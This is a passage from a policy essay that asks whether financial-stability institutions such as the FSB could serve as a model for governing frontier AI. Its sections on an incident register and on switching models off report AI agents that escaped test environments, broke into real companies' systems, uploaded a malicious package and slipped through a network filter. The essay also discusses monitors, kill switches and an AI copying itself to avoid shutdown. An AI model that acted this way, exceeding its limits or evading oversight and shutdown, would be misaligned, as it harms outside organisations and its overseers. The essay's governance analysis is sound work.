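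The method's larger flaw is that its five criteria measure how much people depend on a developer and barely capture how dangerous its models are. A second hypothetical developer, with 1 per cent of the sample on every criterion, would score 100, too low for the list even at the bank threshold. A board that relied on the ranking would ignore this developer even if it had built an unreleased model that was better than any other at breaking into computer systems.

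### Three meanings of systemic risk

People who call AI a systemic risk may mean any of three things. The first is that many users may depend on a few models. The second is that a single model may have abilities dangerous enough to cause widespread harm, which is how the EU's AI Act uses the term. The third is that people may lose control of an AI system, so that it pursues something they didn't intend and they can't stop it.

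In finance, trouble spreads in two main ways. A bank that fails can't repay the banks that lent to it, which lose money and may fail as well. Depositors who see one bank collapse may also fear for their money and withdraw it from others that look similar.

Of the three, dependence on a few models is the closest to a chain of bank failures, but much of the damage would not pass from one victim to the next. If a popular model goes offline, everyone who uses it loses it at the same moment. The breakdown of a payment system that all banks rely on would be similar. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes did not spread from one computer to another, but they grounded flights around the world.

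Such an outage could cause contagion. Customers would rush to rival models, and if the rivals didn't have enough computing capacity for everyone, their existing customers would suffer too. Trading firms could also spread losses. If many of them use the same model to interpret the news, they may all sell the same assets at once, much as banks did in 2008, and the falling prices would hurt firms that don't use AI at all.

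### The withdrawal of June 2026

A case of dependence arose in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had limited it to selected customers. In the second week of June, it released Fable 5, a restricted version of the more advanced Mythos 5, to the public.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic took both models offline to comply with a Trump administration directive barring foreign nationals from using them (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The government cited national security. The order covered everyone who was not a US citizen, including Anthropic employees (Hemmadi, 2026, *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*). Taking the models offline for everyone was presumably the only quick way to comply,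 since checking every user's citizenship would have taken longer.

Users had no notice. A software developer described in *Tech Things* how his AI agent was working on a computer game when he got a message that the model no longer existed (theahura, 2026). He suspected his login, then his own software, until a friend told him what the government had done. A company that had moved its customer service to Fable that week would have faced the same confusion, then a much more serious disruption over the weekend.

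Two days later, on a visit to Ireland before the G7 summit, Carney called the situation "something that can happen with over-reliance on certain models". He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they accepted the situation and failed to "build out and diversify". He also acknowledged that the US government had identified some risks with the new model.

Platt and Seal (2026), in the Bloomberg article *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, reported that Carney drew an analogy with the 2008 crisis and the links between banks it exposed. "We have similar things in terms of model risk," he said, calling for redundancy and diversity. Bankers normally use "model risk" to mean the danger of acting on a model that is wrong or misused. Carney seems to have meant the danger of relying on too few models, even if they work well.

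The comparison with 2008 is fair in one respect. Before that crisis few officials could see how heavily banks depended on one another, and in June 2026 no public authority had a list of the organisations that would stop working without Fable or Mythos. Otherwise the two events were very different. In 2026 no company failed, no losses spread from firm to firm, and the government could end the disruption by reversing its decision. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Fable had also been on general sale for only a few days, so few customers can have built anything essential on it. The same order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would have been a much harder test of Carney's analogy.

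The shock came from a government, which a financial regulator would find odd because the FSB mostly assumes that its members are trying to prevent disruption. A technology stability board would have to monitor its own members' export controls, including those they impose for defensible reasons. It could at least record how much notice users received and which services had a working replacement.

Having more developers, as Carney proposes, reduces dependence on each of them. Canada has an obvious interest in that, as does Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the American move a "massive wake-up call". But if the additional developers also reach the frontier, more organisations will hold models that can do serious harm. The conflict is clearest with models that anyone can download, because neither a foreign government's order nor a recall can take away copies that people already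 have.

### Danger and loss of control

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk does not require contagion between companies. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if it has one customer and no links to other companies. The closest financial comparison would be a defective product, which regulators try to keep off the market. A board would get its useful evidence about this kind of risk from evaluations of the model.

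Cyber attacks are an exception because they can combine dangerous capabilities with dependence. For example, a model could find a flaw in software that thousands of banks run, and an attacker could use it against several of them. Customers of the other banks might then wonder whether their own money is safe, and the trouble would spread as it does in a bank run.

Loss of control is the risk least like financial contagion. If an AI system copied itself onto someone else's computers to avoid being shut down, it would spread more like an infection, and balance sheets would not help anyone trace it. The macroprudential approach is still useful, because agents from several developers may each behave acceptably in tests but cause trouble when they interact.

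A technology stability board would therefore need different evidence for each meaning. It could measure dependence by surveying users, and it would rely on testing institutes for evidence about dangerous abilities. Evidence about loss of control is the hardest to get, because a developer may be the only one to see the early signs.

### What the FSB already does on AI

The FSB has tried to measure dependence within finance. At the request of South Africa's G20 presidency, it surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports the results and acknowledges that the authorities know little.

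Most authorities collect data on the use of AI, usually through questionnaires to financial firms, but they don't agree on what counts as AI. Some banks report a model they have bought and modified as a third party's, while others report it as their own. Fewer than half the authorities collect the data every year, and none collects it more often. The questionnaires generally leave out the AI companies. The FSB found little sign that authorities were examining in depth how easily a firm could replace an AI service, although ease of replacement is one of the five criteria for ranking banks.

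The best figures on firms' dependence on outside AI providers came from Britain. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms to name their main model providers, and the top three made up 44 per cent of the answers in 2024, up from 18 per cent in 2022. Third parties supplied a third of the AI uses that firms reported. Firms rated only about 16 per cent of these third-party applications as highly important to their business, so dependence was growing quickly from a fairly low level. These figures are two years old, and at most a handful of countries publish anything comparable.

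The gaps are wider for other risks. The FSB has no direct measure of whether firms' AI systems push markets in the same direction. It suggests counting how many firms use each popular model, and it mentions work by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao (2024), who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume and in the volatility of share returns. The FSB said it was hard to identify any specific indicators for misaligned systems, meaning those that depart from what their developers or users intended. Financial authorities have got no further than this even with legal powers over banks, so an AI board shouldn't expect quick results from surveys of firms that nobody supervises.

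When Mythos appeared in April 2026, the FSB still had no established way to follow a single new model. It began asking members what they knew, and Macklem promised to share their answers "so that everybody is working with the right information". He said there was no immediate attack or crisis. Claims Journal noted that officials worried that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model. The FSB could pool its members' findings, but most members had not been able to test Mythos, and the FSB had no authority to ask Anthropic for access on their behalf.

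On 10 June, two days before the withdrawal, the FSB published a draft of 12 practices for financial firms, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarised. Under the draft, boards should oversee the use of AI and make clear who is responsible for it, and firms should assess the risks of each use, check their data, test how well the system performs and keep suitable human oversight. The FSB acknowledged that it had not written the practices specifically for frontier AI, though it thought several would help, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. The practices are advice to firms that use AI, and a bank that followed all of them could still lose access to its model.

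Bailey's letter, dated 28 August and published on 31 August, put frontier AI much higher on the agenda. He called cyber risk the most immediate concern because the new models could change the "speed, scale and economics" of attacks. *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) quotes him as saying that this could undermine confidence across the system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers". Dangerous AI abilities combined with dependence on a few providers could start a bank run. He added that differences between countries' laws and defences might also create vulnerabilities.

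He also noted that if AI finds many more flaws, firms will have to repair their software much faster, and hurried repairs can break things when testing can't keep up. He wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. According to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*, he wrote that many jurisdictions lacked the protocols to manage the development and release of frontier models.

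The FSB's members have no regular source of information on what happens inside an AI company before it releases a model, and several of the year's most revealing incidents took place at that stage.

### What a shared incident register would record

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Seers reported for Reuters. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN (August 2026) covered the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express (September 2026) covered the Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's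 AI*.

Anthropic's account is the most useful for deciding what a register should contain. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The table lists this account alongside details that a company in the same position might prefer not to disclose.

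| Entry in the register | Anthropic's account | What a company might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Cybersecurity tests that the models were told were simulated | The exact instructions, and the names of any contractors |
| Cause | A misconfiguration gave the models internet access | How long the connection was open and who missed it |
| Actions | The models broke into real systems; Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository | The technique, which others could copy |
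| Behaviour | The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly | Full records that would let outsiders check this judgement |
| Concealment | None found in the four cases | Ambiguous passages in the models' reasoning |
| Harm | Intrusions into outside organisations | The victims' names and losses |

Four leading companies disclosed similar accidents within about three months, but those dates don't show when each company first noticed a problem. A company that noticed one early could have warned the others in confidence, so that they could check whether their own tests were connected to the internet. Such a warning takes the sender little effort and doesn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous the model is.

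Existing reporting duties may not cover such cases. Under California's law, loss of control over a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show a greater risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, so on a plain reading it probably had no duty under that law to report them. A register limited to serious harm would leave out the accidents that companies can learn from with the least harm. A technology stability board should therefore ask companies to report any case in which a model acts outside the limits of a test, even if nobody is hurt.

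The developer should report first, since it has the records, but others should report too. The organisation that the model broke into may notice first, and an outside testing firm may know how the test was set up. Government testers are another source, and those in Britain reported a separate incident that isn't among Anthropic's four cases. When two parties report the same event, officials can compare the accounts and see what either left out.

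A board could base its reporting format on FIRE, a standard form for reporting operational and cyber incidents that the FSB published in April 2025. The FSB designed it so that a bank operating in several countries would not have to describe the same failure differently to each supervisor, and has since suggested that authorities use it for incidents involving AI. A version for developers would need extra entries for the model, the permissions it had and any sign that it had detected it was being tested.

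Companies would have several reasons to withhold information. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, so a full report might help a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer. It could also give criminals details of the attack and competitors details of an unreleased model. The usual answer in finance is to separate the confidential report from the public one. A developer could give its national authority a full report within days, and the board could send other members a shorter version without the victim's name or the method of attack. Governments might still censor what they pass on, particularly about models they have put under export controls.

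A board would also have to avoid ranking companies by the number of incidents they report. Anthropic disclosed more incidents than the others, which may mean that its models misbehaved more often or that it searched its records more thoroughly. If regulators or journalists ranked companies this way, a company could most easily improve its position by no longer looking for incidents.

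## What replaces the rescue tools of finance when an AI system fails?

Financial authorities expect some banks to fail and prepare for it. A register of AI incidents could help developers avoid repeating one another's accidents, but officials would also need ways to respond during one. In finance they have four main tools: capital, deposit insurance, central-bank lending and resolution.

### How finance prepares for a failure

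A bank's capital absorbs losses first, and the largest banks also have loss-absorbing debt to draw on next. Deposit insurance then protects ordinary customers. In the United States it covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most people have no reason to rush to withdraw their money when they hear a rumour. In a speech published by the BIS in July 2026, a central banker called protecting deposits the main reason for regulating banks, because deposits are most of the money people use.

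Central-bank lending is for a bank that has sound assets but not enough cash. Suppose a bank has $10bn in cash and $90bn in long-term loans, and owes its depositors $92bn. It is solvent, with $8bn to spare. If depositors demand $50bn tomorrow, the bank must raise $40bn by selling loans, and buyers who know it is desperate may pay only 80 cents on the dollar. At that price it has to sell $50bn of loans, which leaves it insolvent, with $40bn in loans and $42bn still owed to depositors. If the central bank lends it the $40bn instead, with the loans as security, the bank keeps all its loans and its $8bn.

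Authorities use resolution when a bank has no reasonable prospect of recovering. They take control, keep its essential services going and impose the losses on its investors. For the largest banks the usual method is a bail-in, which wipes out the shareholders and turns bondholders into the new owners. Authorities try to finish over a weekend, while markets are closed.

### March 2023

The first large test of these arrangements came in March 2023, and the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) compares the plans with what authorities did. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had $209bn in assets. On 8 March it announced that it had lost about $1.8bn selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40bn the next day and were about to withdraw another $100bn when California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

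The bank could in principle have borrowed from the Federal Reserve, but it had not tested its ability to do so in 2022 and did not have the right collateral in place. It had filed its first resolution plan only in December, and officials were still reviewing it. The bank was not on the FSB's list of systemically important banks, and American rules did not require it to hold loss-absorbing debt.

Under the normal rules, customers with deposits above the insured limit would have received part of their uninsured money within a week and a claim on whatever the bank's assets later sold for. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, announced this plan on the Friday. By Sunday Signature Bank was failing too, and the government used a legal exception for systemic risk to protect every depositor at both banks. The FDIC estimated that covering the uninsured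 deposits cost $15.8bn, which it would recover from other banks through a special levy. The Federal Reserve also created a new lending programme for banks in general. Shareholders of the two failed banks lost their investments, as the rules intended.

Credit Suisse was different because it was on the list and its supervisors had been preparing for months. By Saturday 18 March, foreign authorities had near-final documents for a bail-in. Under that plan, the bank would have reopened on Monday with capital worth about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, several times the required level. On Sunday the Swiss government instead arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy Credit Suisse.

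| | Resolution plan | What the Swiss authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Received UBS shares worth CHF 3bn |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds | Lose everything | Lost everything, about CHF 16bn |
| Holders of other loss-absorbing bonds | More than CHF 50bn of their bonds becomes shares | Lost nothing |
| New central-bank lending | CHF 100bn, with a state guarantee | Up to CHF 200bn, half of it with a state guarantee |
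| State cover for losses on assets | Not part of the plan | Up to CHF 9bn, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5bn |
| The bank | Stays independent, under new managers | Merges into UBS |

The merger gave shareholders something but left some bondholders, who normally rank above them, with nothing. The government also used an emergency decree to deny the shareholders of both banks a vote. Credit Suisse had repaid the state-guaranteed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the state's loss cover in August.

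Swiss officials feared that a bail-in days after the American failures would alarm global markets, and they doubted that customers would trust a standalone Credit Suisse, even with plenty of capital. The FSB still concluded that its framework was sound, because the bail-in had been ready as a workable alternative. But the FSB was judging its own standard, and nobody can know whether the bail-in would have succeeded. Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, was more critical. He called the performance of the American and Swiss frameworks "mixed", according to GRIP's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*, because both countries had provided public support and Switzerland had imposed losses outside the resolution rules.

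The planning still helped. Swiss officials had already drafted the law for a lending facility, so the government could create one in a weekend, and foreign regulators knew whom to call. But the public can't rely on a government to follow a plan it made in calmer times. Under pressure, both governments chose the option that seemed most certain to stop the panic, even though it protected people who were supposed to take losses under the rules. Officials in an AI emergency would face similar pressure to depart from their plans, with less practice and probably less time.

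### Switching a model off

Bank resolution is meant to keep services going while the firm fails, but when an AI model malfunctions, the first step may have to be stopping the service.

Andrew Bailey took up this problem on 30 September 2026 in an article on the Bank of England's website. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) described the article as a call for a kill switch, a way to shut a model down at once. The passages quoted in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) are less specific. Bailey worried that self-improving models could leave people less able to oversee them or step in. He proposed starting with rigorous testing, before and after release, to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective". He thought formal regulation might come later but was not the right place to start.

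American politicians were already arguing about who should decide when to shut down an AI system. A bill introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the homeland security secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut down, while Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave the decision with the companies. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, also reported doubts that an off switch would be enough. Large models run in many data centres, which engineers design so that no single fault can stop the service, and the developer may not control them all.

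OpenAI's experience that autumn shows that even a model on a company's own computers can be hard to stop. In August the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own safety framework had committed it to pausing at that threshold. Rules made in advance worked better here than in the Swiss case, although OpenAI both wrote the rule and judged whether it applied.

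OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a procedure for the next emergency. Automated monitors would watch the models, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity they monitored. Staff who received a highest-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

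The next emergency came on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this was a highest-priority alert, they missed the company's deadline by about two hours.

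OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), the pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs offline and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

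The company has also built a central system for halting research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the mechanism. A research job must repeatedly send requests to OpenAI's servers to run the model, and the servers check each time whether the job still has permission. They refuse once staff or a monitor has marked the job as stopped, and they refuse every request if Control Room itself breaks down or someone tampers with it.

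This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or monitor decides to stop the job. Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking the models in its public services offline. Stopping a research job delays the company's work and costs it money. Stopping a public model could also disrupt hospitals, banks and other innocent users, so officials may hesitate to order it. Governments had the same difficulty with large banks in 2008, which is why they created resolution.

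A technology stability board could at least ask each member how quickly its developers can halt a model, who may order the halt and when they last practised it. The FSB drew a similar lesson from Credit Suisse, advising authorities to keep rehearsing their decisions, both at home and with their foreign counterparts.

### Keeping services running and paying for the damage

A government will find it easier to switch off an AI model if its users can move to another. In March 2023 the Bank of England sold Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and customers could use their accounts on Monday. Moving a company from one AI model to another takes longer, because the new model may behave differently in ways that only testing would reveal. Users of Anthropic's models needed a fallback in June 2026, when those models were withdrawn.

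Bailey said in July 2026 that British regulators require banks to prove through stress tests and simulated cyber attacks that they can recover (Investment International, *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*). Regulators could likewise ask a hospital or a bank to run for a day without its main AI supplier. Britain has been slower to supervise the suppliers themselves. It has a regime for companies on which its financial system depends, but in April 2026 members of parliament criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into it that year (The Star, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

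The nearest thing to central-bank lending would be a reserve of computing power. If a large provider went down and its rivals could not take on its customers, a government could give hospitals and emergency services priority on machines it had set aside. A central bank can create money in minutes, but a data centre takes years to build, so the reserve would have to be ready, and mostly idle, before anyone needed it.

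Deposit insurance is harder to apply to AI. It stops bank runs because customers who are sure of getting their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it. A business that loses its AI model needs the service itself, and compensation months later would not help it send out that day's orders.

Insurance makes more sense for the people an AI system harms. It would spread the cost, and insurers could charge careless developers more. But insurers set prices from past claims, and they are still building the tools to price AI risk with confidence, as Insurance Business' *Bank of England chief warns AI cyber risk threatens financial stability* reports. The largest losses could also exceed what any insurer can pay. The United States addressed this problem for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which combined private insurance with a limit on operators' liability. Congress later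 added a second layer of coverage, to which every reactor operator contributes after a serious accident at any plant. Frontier AI developers could form a similar pool, though there are far fewer of them to share the cost.

A resolution plan for an AI company would have to deal with bankruptcy as well as accidents. A bankrupt developer's most valuable asset might be its model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. A bankruptcy court normally tries to get creditors the best price, but the highest bidder for a dangerous model could be someone who can't be trusted with it. A plan could name an organisation to guard the weights and keep the service running for existing customers while they switched to another provider.

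The nearest thing developers have so far is the safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an aspiration. A safety case is mainly an argument that a disaster won't happen, whereas a resolution plan assumes one has. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its safety case for the September run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A developer that also had to plan for that assumption being wrong might have found out earlier that its automatic stop didn't work.

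### Failures that nobody can reverse

All these tools limit the damage after something has gone wrong. The main argument against using the financial model for AI is that the worst failures would leave nothing for such tools to do. It has four premises:

1. Regulators can afford to tolerate failures only if somebody can stop a failure from growing once it has begun.
2. In banking somebody can, because a central bank can create the money that depositors are demanding.
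3. Nobody can recall copied model weights, a pathogen after its release or an AI system that has escaped human control.
4. Some of these failures could do so much harm that no society should accept even one as the price of learning.

If the premises are true, a system of oversight that tolerates failures does not carry over to the worst AI risks.

The first premise is too strong unless it is combined with the fourth. Societies put up with many things they can't reverse, including the leak of a weak model, because the harm is small.

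A central bank can rescue banks, but only within limits. It can create only its own currency, and it can't turn bad loans into good ones. When Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, they owed huge sums in foreign currencies that the country's central bank could not print. The government still kept domestic banking going by moving local deposits into new banks.

The third premise covers three different cases. The evidence is best for copied weights. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. Meta sent takedown notices, but it couldn't delete the copies on private computers. A system such as Control Room wouldn't help, because it refuses requests to OpenAI's own servers, and a stolen copy running elsewhere would never send one.

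Health authorities can't recall a pathogen, but they can sometimes contain it. They stopped the spread of SARS in 2003 by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, after nearly 800 people had died. They could not stop Covid-19 this way. The third case, an AI system beyond human control, is still a prediction. The agent that reached the internet in September was running on OpenAI's machines, and staff could end the run once they acted.

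The fourth premise depends on how bad the worst case is, but a low probability weakens it less than one might expect. If an irreversible catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. After a bank failure with the same odds, a country could expect to recover and write better rules. Bailey seemed to have something like this in mind when he urged central banks to engage with the issue "before the risks become more difficult to contain", though he was not discussing the FSB as a model for AI.

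Most AI failures will probably be ordinary outages and security breaches. In most incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, staff could stop the model and close the gap it had used. A board that worked on fallback suppliers, drills for halting models and incident reports would be useful most of the time. But bank supervisors also see many more small failures than large ones, and they still write their strictest rules for the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

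The other reply is that financial crises do lasting harm too. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied 100 banking crises in *Recovery from Financial Crises* (2014) and found that income per person took about eight years on average to return to its earlier level. Aaron Reeves, Martin McKee and David Stuckler (2014) estimated that the recession after 2008 was associated with at least 10,000 additional suicides in Europe and North America. Central banks can stop a run, but they can't undo these losses. The irreversibility argument therefore overstates the difference between finance and AI if it compares the most repairable part of a banking crisis with the least repairable AI disaster.

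This reply narrows the argument but does not refute it. After 2008, governments could still stop the panic, and they had working institutions to write new rules for banks. The worst AI failures might leave governments unable to stop the damage or to write new rules afterward.

The financial model suits AI failures in which most of the harm stops when somebody turns the AI system off and users can get the service elsewhere. These include outages, sudden withdrawals, a supplier's bankruptcy and most security breaches. But safeguards against the theft of a dangerous model's weights, an AI-assisted pathogen or a loss of control have to work beforehand. For these, officials would need the power to delay training or release, which is closer to refusing a bank a licence than to rescuing one.

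Officials won't always know which class they are dealing with. The gap in OpenAI's network filter let an agent put questions to a chatbot, but a more capable model might have used the same gap to copy itself to other computers. A board that recorded the September incident as minor because it did little harm would have missed that risk.

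## Would the states that host frontier AI take part?

Only a government with authority over a developer can order it to delay training or release, and most frontier developers are in the United States or China. Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a Dutch policy brief, describes the two countries as dominant in models, computing power and applications, and notes that both seek global influence through technical standards. Xi has agreed with Carney only to cooperate more closely on AI governance, and Trump is hostile to anything resembling global governance.

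### What the financial centres wanted in 2009

The United States and Britain had the two largest financial centres and hosted the G20's first three leaders' summits, in Washington, London and Pittsburgh. Their governments had strong reasons to want the FSB. Both had just spent huge sums rescuing their banks, and voters were demanding stricter rules. A bank that has to hold more capital than its foreign rivals may lose business to them, so both governments wanted other countries to tighten their rules too.

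The states that host frontier AI have not had a comparable reason to take part. The accidents of 2026 were alarming, but most did little damage, and the American government has put few burdens on its developers that it would want other countries to match. Both governments also treat AI as a source of military and economic strength. This makes even an equal limit hard to agree on, because the country that thinks it is ahead would give up some of its advantage, while the one behind might suspect its rival of trying to keep it there.

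In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but which did not oblige anyone to act. At a follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

### The American position

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control for the artificial intelligence", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes him as warning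 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In February he had said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to EconoTimes.

Kratsios's September wording leaves some room for dialogue, and American officials take part in international work when they consider it narrow enough. They asked the FSB for its report on AI in finance, and in the same week as the Security Council meeting they agreed with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents. They seem to object mainly to a body that has, or might gain, authority over American companies. They might accept a technology stability board with no more legal force than the FSB, but Canada would have to persuade a president who has already publicly rejected the general idea.

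At home the administration relies on the voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, made a similar criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they will accept and what it will cover.

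Trump also announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". It will coordinate the government's own AI work and its dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) reports that the task force will put the accord into practice with the six companies, and that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

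That idea also has a model in finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects firms and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and has to approve its rules. The SEC is also one of the three American members of the FSB, so Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, has firsthand experience of both arrangements.

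An AI version with similar powers could give the United States the motive it lacks. Companies that had to follow strict rules at home would want their Chinese competitors to face the same costs and would lobby Washington to negotiate. A voluntary accord creates little of this pressure, because a company that finds a commitment too expensive can interpret it loosely.

### China's proposals and the channel to Washington

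China's government has been much more willing to propose institutions. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which endorsed talks within the UN on an international body to govern AI. It also called for all countries, whatever their size or political system, to have equal rights to develop AI, and for developing countries to have a larger voice. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters probably in Shanghai.

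These proposals serve Chinese interests too. The 2023 text opposed "exclusive groups" and coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a clear reference to American export controls on advanced chips. It supported risk-based testing but didn't offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. China could therefore lead such an organisation without exposing its developers to much scrutiny.

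Xi's recent statements on AI have been general. During his September visit to Washington, he said that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). EconoTimes, summarising the Canadian account of his 17 November meeting with Carney, reported that the two leaders recognised AI's potential and risks and backed safe, responsible development through international cooperation and dialogue. Agreeing to this would not have required either leader to change any policy.

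China, unlike the United States, has a national authority with legal power over AI services. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules enforced chiefly by the Cyberspace Administration, which can require a security assessment. A Chinese delegate could therefore change a rule at home. But much of the regulation concerns political content. Clingendael pointed out that it requires AI output to reflect "socialist core values", which has little to do with whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on a power station.

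China's record in the FSB is a reasonable argument for inviting it to join a technology stability board. China joined the FSB in 2009, negotiated extra time to meet the standard on loss-absorbing funds, and then adopted the standard. It might accept a technology stability board on similar terms, particularly if it had helped to write the charter.

The channel for AI incidents is the most concrete thing the US and China have agreed on. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that officials would also use it to discuss risks and benefits, and that they had scheduled a separate AI dialogue for November. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the summit emphasized working-level contacts in an attempt to make relations more durable. Within a week, however, The Star's headline, *Trump rejects calls to work with China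 on AI safety* (2026), suggested that the president was prepared to do little more.

Such a channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. One advantage of a board with regular meetings over a hotline is that the officials would already know one another before an emergency.

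### The joint statement of September 2026

Other governments were already organising. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, drew up a joint appeal, which Carney signed. The appeal was published on 21 September and contains separate requests to companies, governments and UN members (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

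Reports differ on whether 20 or 21 countries signed. The list published that day has 22 names, but one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, and two are Finland's president and prime minister. That leaves 20 countries, the figure Stubb's office also gave in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026, in Finnish). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The statement was open to further signatures, so another country may have joined overnight, or the count of 21 may include Finland twice.

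The leaders called on UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Verification would go beyond the FSB's model, because it means checking what developers do, whereas FSB reviewers mostly examine authorities. But the leaders promised only to explore the idea, and they did not mention a technology stability board.

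Their wording on tests is also weaker than the headlines suggested. They asked companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", but did not commit to passing laws requiring it.

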